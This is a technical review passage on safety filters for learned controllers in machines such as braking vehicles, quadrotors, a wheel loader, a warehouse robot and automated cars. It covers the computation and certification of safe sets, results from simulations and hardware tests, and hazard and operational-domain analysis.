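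The average solving time is a poor measure of safety because one slow solve can cause a collision. In the braking example, the predictive filter must act at 3.8 m. Suppose the solver usually finishes within its 0.05-second cycle but once takes 0.2 seconds, during which the vehicle keeps its old command. The vehicle travels 1.2 m in that time, starts braking at 2.6 m and hits the obstacle at about 3.2 m/s. The solver can also stop at a poor trial sequence and report that no plan exists when there is one.

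A stored fallback plan protects against both failures. If the model is exact, the rest of the last valid plan still works, as in the induction proof for these filters, so the filter can follow it whenever the solver misses its deadline. In the example, the plan from the previous cycle already includes braking at 3.8 m, so the delay does no harm. If the solver keeps failing, the machine follows the plan into the terminal set and stays there, which interrupts work.

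The fallback also makes the safety proof less dependent on the solver. If separate software simulates each new plan and rejects any that breaks a limit, a solver failure can stop the machine but cannot make it unsafe. This should simplify the software evidence needed for certification, although the checker, storage and timing must still be reliable.

A stored plan can fail if its assumptions don't hold. For example, a gust can push the machine off the planned path, or a new obstacle can block it. Robust versions surround the path with a tube that contains every deviation the disturbance bound allows, and tighten the limits so that the whole tube stays safe. Hsu and colleagues note that this can require intensive computation for machines with many variables or complex constraints.

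### Safe sets defined by a backup controller

Another approach needs less computation because it replaces the search with a simulation. The filter takes the proposed command, predicts the next state and simulates the backup controller from there. If the backup reaches a known safe set without causing harm, the filter allows the command. Otherwise the backup takes over. The safe set consists of all states from which this test succeeds, and no one has to write it down or store it. A 30-step simulation takes 30 evaluations of the model whether the machine has two state variables or twelve.

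The size of the safe set depends on the backup manoeuvre. Full braking gives the vehicle the largest possible set. A backup that brakes at only 2 m/s² needs 9 m to stop from 6 m/s, so the vehicle in the example, which starts 8 m away, would begin outside the set. According to Wabersich and colleagues, earlier research found that a well-designed backup can come close to the largest safe set. The designer then looks for a good manoeuvre instead of a good function, which is often easier for an engineer who knows the machine. With disturbances, one simulation is no longer enough, because the filter must enclose all the paths the machine could take. A loose enclosure makes the filter reject safe commands.

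The backup can even be a neural network. Hsu and colleagues describe training one against a second network that generates worst-case disturbances, then checking the backup's manoeuvre at run time. Nobody has to prove that the backup is safe everywhere, because the filter relies on it only where the check succeeds. Implicit safe sets are therefore one of the more practical answers to the scaling problem, provided that the machine can reach a safe state quickly. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so it needs a more elaborate terminal set.

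### Changing surroundings and other machines

A safe set computed in advance assumes certain obstacles. Hess and colleagues describe two ways to deal with new ones. The filter can recompute the set during operation, usually with simplified dynamics and shapes that make the result more conservative. Or the designer can prove in advance that a fixed region is invariant, and the machine then has to make sure that the region contains no obstacles.

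Hsu and colleagues prove that a simple rule keeps a robot safe while it explores an unmapped but static building. The robot accepts a command only if it can still brake to a stop inside the space it has already seen to be free. The proof holds only if this free space never shrinks, so it no longer applies when a person walks into that space.

Fast recomputation helps but is not enough by itself. When conditions change, the new safe set may not contain the machine's current state, and then no command is certain to keep it safe. To rule this out, the designer has to bound how quickly the surroundings can change and include that bound in the calculation. Weekly and Bayen demonstrated their solver by dispatching simulated quadcopters to fires in changing wind. They left a closed-loop test of a safety filter that recomputes its set online to future work.

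Other machines add state variables. Two aircraft, each with a position and a heading, need only three variables in total because only their relative position and heading matter. A third aircraft adds three more, which brings the grid back to 10¹² points. Checking machines in pairs takes less computation, since ten machines form only 45 pairs, but a manoeuvre that avoids one machine may cause a collision with another.

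The filter also needs an assumption about how other agents will behave. Under a worst-case assumption, a robot in a crowd may have no acceptable move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Filters that narrow the assumption by observing people's behaviour let the robot move more freely, but Hsu and colleagues warn that these filters usually lose the guarantee of safety for all time unless the designer adds assumptions about how people behave.

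### Learned certificates need their own proof

Neural networks can represent barrier or value functions without a grid. Training a barrier network involves sampling many states and penalising the network wherever it violates the barrier conditions. The trained network is quick to evaluate, but training checks only finitely many states. A violation between samples could let the machine leave the safe set, so the trained function is only a candidate until a verifier confirms that the conditions hold at every state.

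In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) call this verification the main computational bottleneck. Their method divides the state space into small regions and computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its gradient and the machine's dynamics in each one. If the bounds show that the conditions hold, the region is verified. If they show a violation, the candidate fails. If they are too loose to decide, the method splits the region and checks each part.

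On one benchmark, this method verified a network with two hidden layers of 64 units in 1.7 seconds, while dReal, a general solver for logical formulas over real numbers, took 635 seconds. The largest network, with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units (about 66,000 parameters), took 145 seconds to verify, and dReal did not finish within the time limit. These runs used an old consumer graphics card, so current hardware should handle larger networks.

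The number of state variables matters as much as the size of the network. Another network with two layers of 64 units took 2,147 seconds and about three million regions, apparently on the benchmark of a cart balancing a pole, which has only four state variables. Splitting regions only where the proof is difficult takes fewer regions than a uniform grid, but the number can still grow exponentially. The proofs also use a model without disturbances, and adding disturbances would make the conditions harder to satisfy.

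Some systems have a structure that avoids this growth. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) verified neural certificates for a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659. Both are monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers a later state variable. For example, adding cars to one road never reduces traffic anywhere later. Checking the extreme corner of a region therefore covers all the states in it. Under mild conditions, the number of simulator queries grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

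The unsafe states must follow the same ordering, so raising any variable in an unsafe state must give another unsafe state. The braking vehicle meets this condition because being closer to the obstacle or moving faster is always worse, but a drone flying between two walls does not, because moving away from one wall brings it nearer the other. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the embedding can make the safe set more conservative. Their results show that thousands of variables are manageable for suitable networks, but these results do not carry over directly to a twelve-variable robot arm.

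### The effort of certifying a safe set

Besides computing the set, the developer has to justify the bound on numerical error, the verifier's result or the backup's terminal set, and show that the proof covers the machine's actual actuators. Hess and colleagues warn that certification can take as much effort as validating the controller itself.

If certifying a safe set takes as much effort as validating a controller, the filter saves effort only when the set is reused. A company that retrains its controller ten times on an unchanged machine certifies the set once and may avoid much of the repeated validation. A company with one controller on one specialised machine saves no effort on the first release, and it has to certify the set again if a new gripper or a heavier payload changes the dynamics.

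## What simulations and hardware tests show

A safe set protects a machine only if the filter can enforce it on a real computer, with imperfect sensors and a controller that changes with training. Researchers have tested whether filters can do this mostly in simulation and occasionally on hardware.

### Safety between samples

The barrier rule ḣ ≥ −α(h) has to hold at every instant, so in theory the computer must solve the filter's optimisation problem continuously. Real filters solve it once per sampling period and hold the command until the next period. The command satisfies the rule when the computer calculates it, but the machine keeps moving, so the same command may violate the rule before the next update.

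Suppose a switching filter checks the braking vehicle every 0.05 seconds. At one check, the vehicle may be traveling at 6 m/s with 3.65 m remaining, and the filter lets the learned controller's command through because stopping takes only 3.6 m. At the next check, 3.35 m remain, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 1.6 m/s despite full braking. The designer can prevent this by adding the distance the vehicle travels between checks to the margin.

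Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations...*, study a less obvious failure in a model they fitted to data from a real quadrotor. The model's two state variables, x₁ and x₂, behave like position and speed. The safe set is the ellipse where h = 1 − 1.31x₁² − 4x₂² is non-negative. The command u enters ḣ only through the term −145x₂u, which vanishes when the speed is zero. Any command therefore satisfies the barrier rule when the quadrotor is momentarily at rest. If it is at rest on the boundary, a command that pushes it outward takes it out of the set before the next sample.

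In the simulation, a constant command pushed the quadrotor towards the safe set's boundary for 15 seconds. The quadrotor left the set even though the filter ran 1,000 times a second. Near the problem states, the filter can also chatter, because it accepts a large command at one sample and has to correct it at the next.

Three proposed remedies were tested in simulation and on a real quadrotor. The first adds a penalty that pulls the command towards a backup controller as the command's influence on the barrier function h fades. This needs almost no extra computation, but the backup must steer the machine back to states where the filter works, or it stays in control permanently. The second shifts or rotates the safe set so that the problem states lie where the learned controller is known to be safe, but the new set must then be verified. The third replaces the ellipse with several flat-sided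 barriers, each of which the command can always influence. These barriers only produce convex sets, which may leave out useful states.

*Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2024) cites a proof that every closed and bounded safe set described by one smooth barrier function contains problem states. The paper also develops the remedy of using several barriers, adding a procedure for constructing them and an upper limit on the sampling period. On a real quadrotor, the filter with one barrier chattered and let the quadrotor leave the safe set, while the filter with several barriers kept it inside.

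Setting a limit on the sampling period requires a bound on how far the machine can move between samples. Some proofs also require a bound on how sharply the filtered command changes with the state, which is awkward when a neural network supplies the original command. Designers can avoid the second bound by tightening the barrier rule according to the sampling period. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) does this by calculating an extra margin at each sample, which keeps the barrier non-negative for the whole period if the optimisation has a solution when the period begins.

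In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) designed a filter for industrial systems with a single parameter that sets how early it intervenes. For processors too slow to finish the exact calculation in time, they offer a faster, learned approximation, but the safety guarantee covers only the exact calculation.

### Chattering and multi-step filters

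Predictive filters can chatter too. The usual version looks for a safe plan but compares only its first command with the learned controller's. Near an obstacle, it may brake, let the controller accelerate at the next step, then brake again. A multi-step filter simulates the learned controller over the planning horizon and keeps the whole plan close to that simulation, so it can begin a gentle detour early.

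In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) compared both versions of the filter on a simulated Caterpillar 966, a 23.2-ton loader that bends in the middle to steer. They included a third filter, an enhanced multi-step version that also penalises predicted deviations of the front and rear bodies from the intended path. All three filters had the same safety constraints and penalty on abrupt commands, and each had to guide the loader around several obstacles.

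| | Single-step | Multi-step | Enhanced multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change to the speed command | 1.304 m/s | 0.010 m/s | 0.022 m/s |
| Mean change to the steering command | 0.027 rad | 0.072 rad | 0.082 rad |
| Mean rate of change of the speed command | 2.040 m/s² | 0.136 m/s² | 0.229 m/s² |
| Smallest clearance | 0.17 m | 1.59 m | 1.08 m |
| Mean distance from the reference position | 1.65 m, up to the first obstacle | 3.60 m | 1.49 m |
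| Completion time | Never finished | 177.3 s | 137.3 s |

The single-step filter prevented a collision, but after 27 seconds its commands began to chatter, and the loader never got past the first obstacle. Chattering commands could damage a real loader's transmission. The ordinary multi-step filter changed the learned controller's commands least overall, yet the loader strayed far from its path. With the enhanced filter, the loader finished 23% sooner than with the ordinary one, which suggests that how little a filter changes the commands is a poor guide to how well the loader performs its task. These results come from one course, and the study doesn't report how long the loader took without a filter.

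### The wheel loader on a work site

The real loader carries only a GPS receiver, a steering-angle sensor and an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. These do not measure the engaged gear or the hydraulic pressures, so an accurate physical model is not feasible. Roullier and colleagues therefore used two layers of control. In the lower layer, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning tracks the speed commands 100 times a second. With this network in control, the loader's response is regular enough for a simple formula to predict. In the upper layer, the filter uses that formula to correct the speed and steering commands of a second learned controller four times a second.

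The filter enlarges every obstacle by a margin for model error. The team set this margin to the largest distance between predicted and actual positions in recorded runs. They proved that the loader stays safe as long as the error stays within the margin. The recordings may not represent a new surface or a worn tyre.

The team then tested the enhanced filter in a production cycle with narrow corridors at the loading and unloading areas. To make the test harder, they placed the reference path 0.75 m from a corridor wall. The loader is about 3 m wide, so it could not follow that path without touching the wall. With the filter, the loader's side stayed about 0.5 m from the wall, and the loader returned to the path afterwards.

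The filter should send a command every 0.25 seconds, and the stopping-distance formula allows for one such period of delay. In this run, the average interval was 0.28 seconds, and one interval reached 0.59 seconds while the loader was creeping towards its final position. These delays caused no trouble, but an engineer who wanted to rely on the proof would have to increase the delay allowance or speed up the software.

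### A calibrated margin that fails after training

Many learning-based filters use a margin calibrated on recorded data. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) shows how such a margin can fail once the controller learns. A Koopman model describes a non-linear machine with a longer list of variables that evolves almost linearly. This keeps the barrier filter fast, and in these tests it needed at most 0.18 milliseconds per step on one processor core. The filter tightens its barrier rule by a margin meant to cover the model's error on 95% of steps.

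The study compares two ways of handling the margin on Walker and HalfCheetah, two simulated legged robots that earn reward for running but have a speed limit. In one version, the margin keeps its calibrated value throughout training. In the other, it grows whenever the model error exceeds it and shrinks slightly otherwise, until about 95% of the errors fall within it, and it stays fixed once training ends. The team trained five controllers with each version and tested each controller on 50 episodes.

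| Robot | Margin during training | Steps over the speed limit | Steps with an intervention | Return (total reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Fixed | 31.9% | about 10% | 3,095 |
| Walker | Adapted | 2.4% | about 26% | 2,540 |
| HalfCheetah | Fixed | 72.3% | about 53% | 3,219 |
| HalfCheetah | Adapted | 0.0% | about 86% | 2,710 |

The figures therefore compare separately trained controllers, all tested with frozen margins. They do not describe one filter that deteriorated during use.

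The margin fails because the learned controller encounters situations that the calibration data did not represent. The team first collected data with an existing controller plus a little random noise. Only about 3% of the variation in its commands was independent of the state, so the fitting procedure could not separate the effect of a command from the effect of the state that prompted it. Similarly, if a driver braked hard only on ice, the records would make it seem that hard braking barely slows a car. In one quadrotor model, the estimated effect of a motor on vertical speed had the wrong sign.

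Such a model still predicts well while the original controller is flying, but reinforcement learning then produces controllers that issue different commands in the same states. On one quadrotor task, the margin covered the model's prediction error on a median of 31% of steps instead of 95%.

Adding more random noise during data collection largely solved the problem for the quadrotors, raising median coverage to between 88% and 96%. Recalibrating the margins on new data without improving the model made them 5 to 13 times larger, and some then used up most of the available control authority. For the legged robots, coverage stayed at 64% and 53% even with more noise, probably because the model captures foot contact poorly. The comparison in the table uses these improved models.

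A good model does not keep the system safe if the actuators are too weak. When the simulated three-dimensional quadrotor was 5% heavier than expected, it broke its altitude limit in every episode. Replacing the Koopman model with the simulator's own nominal physical model made no difference, because the extra weight used up half of the available thrust adjustment. The filter also failed in a corridor where a robot had to turn before it could push away from a wall. Because the filter looked only one step ahead, it could not plan the turn, and 26% of episodes were unsafe.

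### Certifying the closed loop by testing

Kushwaha and Biron conclude that calibrating errors step by step cannot give a useful guarantee for a whole episode, so they test the complete system instead. They freeze the controller, choose a list of margins from large to small and run 300 new episodes with the largest. If at most 8 episodes contain a violation, a binomial test supports the claim that the chance of an unsafe episode is no more than 5%. They then try the next margin on fresh episodes and stop at the first margin that fails the test. The chance that this procedure returns a margin that breaks the 5% limit is at most 5%.

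The test needs no assumption about the model. Of 80 controllers trained with the filter, 68 passed, and none of those exceeded the limit in 200 further episodes. The test also works for controllers trained by other methods. Of 120 such controllers, 78 passed without a filter and 114 passed with one added after training.

Obtaining the certificate substantially reduced the legged robots' performance. With the adapted margins, few steps were unsafe, but 80% of Walker episodes and 28% of HalfCheetah episodes still contained at least one unsafe step. Larger margins reduced both figures to 0.1%, but Walker's return fell from 2,546 to 318 and HalfCheetah's from 2,710 to 1,878, mainly because the robots moved slowly.

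A 5% chance of violation per episode is far too high for most dangerous machines. Supporting a limit of one in a million with the same confidence would require about three million episodes without a violation. The certificate also applies only to the starting conditions and environment of the tests. Any retraining invalidates it, so the company loses much of the benefit of a filter that stays valid when the controller changes.

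### Filters that are themselves learned

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, tested a filter that works from camera images. A neural network approximates the Hamilton-Jacobi value, and the filter switches to a learned backup when the value of the proposed command falls below a threshold. Their method, a form of conformal calibration, raises this threshold after the network has overestimated safety and lowers it after a run of good predictions. This limits the long-run share of steps on which the overestimate exceeds the current allowance, but it cannot rule out a violation at any particular step.

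In a simulated driving task with obstacles, the task controller alone spent 287 of 1,000 steps in states that the network classified as unsafe. A fixed threshold reduced this to 140, and the adaptive one reduced it to between 20 and 54, depending on the target error rate. These counts are based on the network's own safety estimates rather than collisions, so the results could look better than they are if the network misclassifies dangerous states as safe.

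The filter in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) uses several neural networks to predict the machine's motion. It treats predictions as unreliable where the networks disagree, and forbids plans that enter those regions. Elsewhere it surrounds the predicted path with a tube, as other robust predictive filters do. On a simulated cart balancing a pole, the tube contained all 100,000 trajectories the team generated, but the team calculated it using smoothness and noise limits that designers often do not know.

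The main tests, on a pendulum, a cart and pole, and a drone with twelve state variables, used a simpler calculation. The simplified filter allowed fewer violations during training than an earlier neural-network filter and matched the return of unfiltered learning. However, the simplifications break the formal guarantee, so these results are not for the filter that was proved safe, and the solver is still too slow for real-time use.

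Another approach learns the limit on the command directly. Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, train a network to draw a line between safe and unsafe commands in each state. In simulation, the learned filter came close to one built from the true equations. Its behavior depends on how far ahead the designer looks when labeling the training data. With a short look-ahead, the filter acts only near the safety boundary, while with a long one it acts earlier but may reject every command.

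### How much performance the filters cost

The measured loss in performance from adding a filter varies greatly with the task. The table compares controllers with and without a filter in simulations by Kushwaha and Biron and by Huriot and colleagues. The return is the total reward, so higher is better.

| Task | Steps with an intervention | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 1.8% | Return 137 | Return 136 |
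| Steering a car past two obstacles | 3.7% | 603 steps to finish | 605 steps to finish |
| Walker with a speed limit | about 26% | Return 4,347 | Return 2,540 |
| Driving to goals among obstacles | 46% | 5.9 goals | 0.8 goals |
| HalfCheetah with a speed limit | about 86% | Return 10,194 | Return 2,710 |

A filter reduces performance only slightly if the best way to do the task is already mostly safe. The legged robots lose a lot of reward because they earn it by running faster than the limit allows, and any method that enforces the limit gives up that reward. Controllers trained with a penalty for speeding, and no filter, stayed within the limit on practically every step and earned slightly more than the filtered ones. On the cart and pole, the penalty method broke the safety limits in up to 6% of episodes, while the filtered controllers never did. A conflict between reward and the safety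 limit does not explain the loss in the goal-driving task, since a fixed threshold reduced the count to 1.2 goals and the learned backup was in control almost half the time.

Part of the performance loss comes from how filters choose a correction. Most pick the safe command closest to the original, which treats changes in every direction as equally important. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, weight each direction by how strongly it affects the expected future reward. For example, suppose that changing the steering by s and the braking by b reduces performance by ½(10s² + b²), and that safety requires s + b ≥ 1. The closest safe correction, s = b = 0.5, reduces performance by 1.38. The weighted filter chooses s = 0.09 and b = 0.91, which reduces it by 0.45. Both are safe because the weighting changes only the choice among permitted commands. In a quadrotor simulation,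 the weighted filter lost less performance than the ordinary one, but the method needs a good estimate of future reward.

A filter can also prevent the controller from learning. Kushwaha and Biron found that the controller never learned the task in 4 of 10 training runs on the cart and pole. In a stalled run, the filter had turned 55% of the possible commands into the same safe command, so the learning algorithm could not rank them. With a small penalty for each correction, all four runs recovered.

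### Hardware, duration and the laboratory

Of the eight studies with experimental results in this section, only the two quadrotor studies and the wheel-loader study used real hardware. The loader was the only industrial machine among them and the only one tested under working conditions. Its simulated course took about two to three minutes, and the three paths that the real loader drove without a filter took about 45 seconds each. The real loader ran with a filter for only one production cycle, with no comparison with the other filters.

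Short tests can reveal a design fault, as the quadrotor experiments did, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, five minutes without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 36 per hour. Ruling out rates above one per 1,000 hours with the same confidence takes about 3,000 hours without a failure. A long test would also expose the filter to wear, weather and changing loads, which the loader's margin has to cover.

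Simulations can supply many more hours of testing than hardware, but their results depend on details that are easy to miss. Kushwaha and Biron audited an earlier version of their own study and found that the benchmark had silently replaced their starting conditions, so many quadrotor episodes began outside the permitted angles. The reference path also exceeded the speed limit on 41% of its steps. They withdrew their claim of a 96.8% reduction in violations. In the corrected evaluation, a controller they had previously reported as having no violations had them on about 14% of steps.

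## What hazard analyses show about the operational design domain

A safety filter enforces only the specified constraints, for identified hazards, within a validated operational design domain (ODD). Researchers settle all three when they choose the task for an experiment, but a company has to work them out through hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a machine could cause harm. If the designers of the braking vehicle list only collision with an obstacle ahead as a hazard, their filter will brake at full force to prevent it, even if that throws the load onto someone walking alongside.

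### The factor that a filter reduces

Functional safety standards define risk as a combination of how severe the harm would be and how probable it is. Hess and colleagues break it down into four factors:

rate of severe harm = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C).

R_HB is the rate of hazardous behaviour, such as the learned controller failing to slow down. P(E|HB) is the probability that this behaviour leads to a critical event, for example because there is an obstacle ahead. P(C|E) is the probability that the event cannot be controlled, and P(S|C) is the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm. The product of these four terms has to stay below an acceptance criterion, which depends on the industry and its regulators.

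A filter mainly reduces P(C|E), the probability that a critical event is uncontrollable. With a complete model and perfect measurements, it would reduce this probability to zero. As a hypothetical example of an incomplete model, suppose 1% of critical events fall outside the modelled conditions and half of those are uncontrollable. P(C|E) is then 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, even if the filter is proven to keep the other 99% controllable.

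Now suppose the controller behaves hazardously once in 100 hours, one such case in ten becomes critical, and one uncontrolled event in ten causes severe harm. If 20% of critical events would be uncontrollable without the filter, the filter reduces the rate of severe harm fortyfold, from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A better proof cannot lower the rate further, so the company has to make the unmodelled events rarer or handle them better.

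Hess and colleagues describe two ways to treat disturbances beyond the specified limits. The developer can exclude them as operation outside the ODD, or show that they are rare enough. Excluding strong crosswinds from the ODD does not make them less frequent, so in practice the developer needs evidence about how often the machine will meet them under either option.

### Amazon's analysis of a warehouse robot

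*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) presents an analysis by Amazon Robotics of a robot that carries stock through a warehouse where people work. The method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from losses such as an injured worker and identifies the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then maps who or what controls the machine, looks for commands that would be unsafe in some context, and asks what could cause them. A missing or late stop command counts as unsafe even if every part works as designed. The figures below come from scenarios that Negri uses to derive requirements, not from field data.

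The robot travels at up to 2 m/s. It must stay further from any person than its braking distance, and slow to 1 m/s within 2 m of a person and to 0.5 m/s within 1 m. A filter could provably enforce limits like these, but it would fail in several of the scenarios.

In the first case, a passing robot blocks another robot's lidar (a laser distance scanner) for 67 milliseconds, and a person steps into the blind spot. The robot with the blocked lidar travels only about 13 cm in that time, so a designer who has listed the blind spot as a hazard can allow for it with a slightly larger margin.

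In another scenario, the colour temperature of the lighting shifts from 4,000 to 5,500 kelvin, a cooler white, and the accuracy of the robot's perception falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. The ODD specifies fluorescent and LED lighting of 1,000 to 10,000 lux but no colour temperature, so the robot can remain inside its ODD throughout.

Latency grows with fleet size. In one scenario, a system designed for 20 robots has 50, and the delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At full speed, a robot travels 4 cm during the shorter delay and 36 cm during the longer one. The analysis requires a stop command within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases and within 150 milliseconds in all of them. Yet the ODD allows up to 40 robots per zone, so a zone with 30 could exceed the design size and still comply. In a related scenario, 15 people and only 8 robots produce a total delay of 116 milliseconds,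 although each component meets its own specification. The ODD sets no limit on the number of people.

Negri proposes a supervisor that monitors the robot for unfamiliar inputs, gradual drift, delays and failing sensors. It can slow the robot, whereas the existing safety logic allows only normal operation or an emergency stop. One requirement is to reduce speed to 0.5 m/s within two seconds of detecting a problem, during which a robot at full speed could travel almost 4 m. In March 2026 the supervisor was still in development, and Amazon had not yet scheduled either a 30-day pilot with 10 robots or a six-month trial with 120. According to Negri's slides, the design satisfies all eight safety requirements, but this is a claim about the architecture, and the slides include no invariance proof.

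### Objects that perception misses

A filter can only keep its distance from obstacles that the perception system reports. One of Amazon's requirements is to detect hazards in at least 98% of 50,000 scenarios, which allows up to 1,000 misses. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) distinguishes missed detections, after which the planning software treats an unsafe state as safe and may not brake, from false alarms, after which it may make an emergency stop in a safe state.

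In the braking example, the vehicle needs 3.6 m to stop from 6 m/s. If its sensors first detect the obstacle 3 m away, it will hit the obstacle at about 2.4 m/s, even if the filter is correct and the brakes work perfectly.

Repeated measurements help if the errors are independent. A detector that misses a person in 2% of images would then miss the same person three times in a row eight times in a million. But the cause of a miss often persists from one image to the next. Another of Negri's scenarios involves workers in yellow vests, which the training data did not represent properly. A detector that fails on a yellow vest may fail on every image of it.

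*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) accounts for missed detections in the filter's guarantee. It assumes a minimum probability of detecting an unsafe region, which depends on the region's position relative to the robot, and derives a probability of staying safe over a trajectory of a given length. Situations in which detection cannot work get a separate share of the permitted risk, but someone still has to estimate how common they are.

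### Safe distances when the road changes

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for automated driving that works much like a switching filter. While a car keeps a safe distance, it may accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits. Otherwise, it must carry out a prescribed response. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) points out that the rules cannot guarantee safety without assumptions about other vehicles.

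For a car following another, the minimum distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. In the worst case the front car brakes at its maximum, b_max, while the rear car keeps accelerating at a for the response time ρ and then brakes at no less than b_min. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

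Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that this formula misses some collisions because it compares only the positions where the two cars stop, and they can collide before then. For example, suppose the rear car is travelling at 25 m/s and can brake at 10 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 15 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s². With an instant response, the rear car stops in 31 m and the front car in 37.5 m, so the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But the gap shrinks by 7.1 m before the speeds match, so the cars collide if they start less than 7.1 m apart. Koopman and colleagues added a term for such cases.

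Choosing b_min is harder. The next table uses their results for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second and a front car that can brake at up to 1 g (about 9.8 m/s²).

| Braking the rear car can rely on | Minimum distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 g | 16.7 m | 0.7 s |
| 0.6 g | 40.5 m | 1.6 s |
| 0.3 g | 100.1 m | 4.0 s |
| 0.1 g | 338.2 m | 13.5 s |
| 0.05 g, as on ice | 695.3 m | 27.8 s |

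A single bound that covers ice would require almost 700 m between cars on a dry summer day. Bad brakes, worn tyres, wet discs and downhill slopes also reduce b_min. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, a 10% downhill gradient cancels the braking force. Cornering leaves less friction for braking. If the tyres can provide 0.5 g in total and a bend takes 0.3 g, 0.4 g is left. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, describes the rules in coordinates that follow the lane and leave out the road's geometry, so a proof in those coordinates needs braking limits that already allow for hills and bends.

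Sometimes no following distance is enough to prevent a collision. Koopman and colleagues describe two cars crossing a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The front car slides across the ice and up the far side, then slides back down and hits the car behind, which cannot stop either. A front car can also stop faster than any brakes allow if a boulder falls in its path.

The proposed remedy is to divide the ODD into many small regions, called micro-ODDs, each with its own limits on friction, slope and other conditions. Engineers can prove a safe distance for each region and test its worst case on a track. While driving, the system estimates which region it is in. The proofs don't depend on this estimate, but safety on the road does. If the system selects a dry-road region while the car is on ice, it may keep a distance of 40 m when it needs 695 m.

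In *VLM-CASE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) made this choice with a vision-language model, which interprets images and answers in text. The model classified the road surface, weather and light every two seconds. A fixed mapping turned these labels into values for friction and visibility, which set the safety limits for a controller running 20 times a second. The system completed every trial in a driving simulator and outperformed a conventional controller. However, its safety guarantee depends on a learned classifier whose only surface labels are dry, wet and snow, with none for clear ice. At 25 m/s, the car also travels 50 m between classifications.

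### Agreeing on what other road users may do

The industry has begun to standardise some of these assumptions. IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in each of a set of scenarios. For a vehicle following another, for instance, they must assume a limit on how hard the one in front will brake. According to IEEE's overview (2022), the assumptions cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

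How much a filter restricts driving depends heavily on the maximum speed it assumes for pedestrians. The same overview cites maximum speeds from 1.8 m/s for walkers in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for a runner. In two seconds, a pedestrian could move 3.6 m at the lower speed and almost 25 m at the higher. A filter that assumed the higher speed near every pavement would bring city traffic close to a standstill.

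IEEE published guidance on selecting and validating such values in April 2025. An amendment in May 2026 added scenarios and road users (IEEE, 2026). The working group includes Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia. The standard gives developers a common list to check, but according to IEEE's working-group page, it does not cover perception or prediction errors or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

### Detecting the edge of the domain

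The guarantee holds only inside the ODD, so the system has to detect when it is about to leave. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) breaks this task down for automated trucks that drive between freight hubs. The truck must classify each relevant condition correctly, detect when one is outside its permitted range, and start a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. The developer can then track how often these manoeuvres succeed.

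A truck can easily check its location or speed against a limit, but checking whether a learned component can cope with the current input is much harder. The ODD describes the world in terms such as weather and road type, while a neural network depends on the range of its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that the training data cover only part of the ODD, so an input can fall within the ODD and still be unfamiliar to the network. The lighting in Amazon's warehouse is an example.

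*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) rules out using a learned detector, such as another neural network, to find unfamiliar inputs, because the detector would need its own safety argument and ODD.

Detection also has to come early enough. Suppose the braking vehicle is travelling at 12 m/s towards a patch of ice, with an obstacle 30 m beyond the edge of the ice. The vehicle can brake at only 1 m/s² on ice, so it must slow to 7.7 m/s before reaching it to stop in time. Slowing that much takes 8.4 m of dry road, so a sensor that detects ice only under the wheels is too late. The filter needs a safe set that includes the transition between surfaces, not just one for each surface.

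### When stopping is not safe

For many ground vehicles, the fallback is to stop. SAE J3016, the standard terminology for automated driving, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) distinguishes this from a safe state, in which the remaining risk is acceptable. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway or on a level crossing may have reached a minimal risk condition without being in a safe state.

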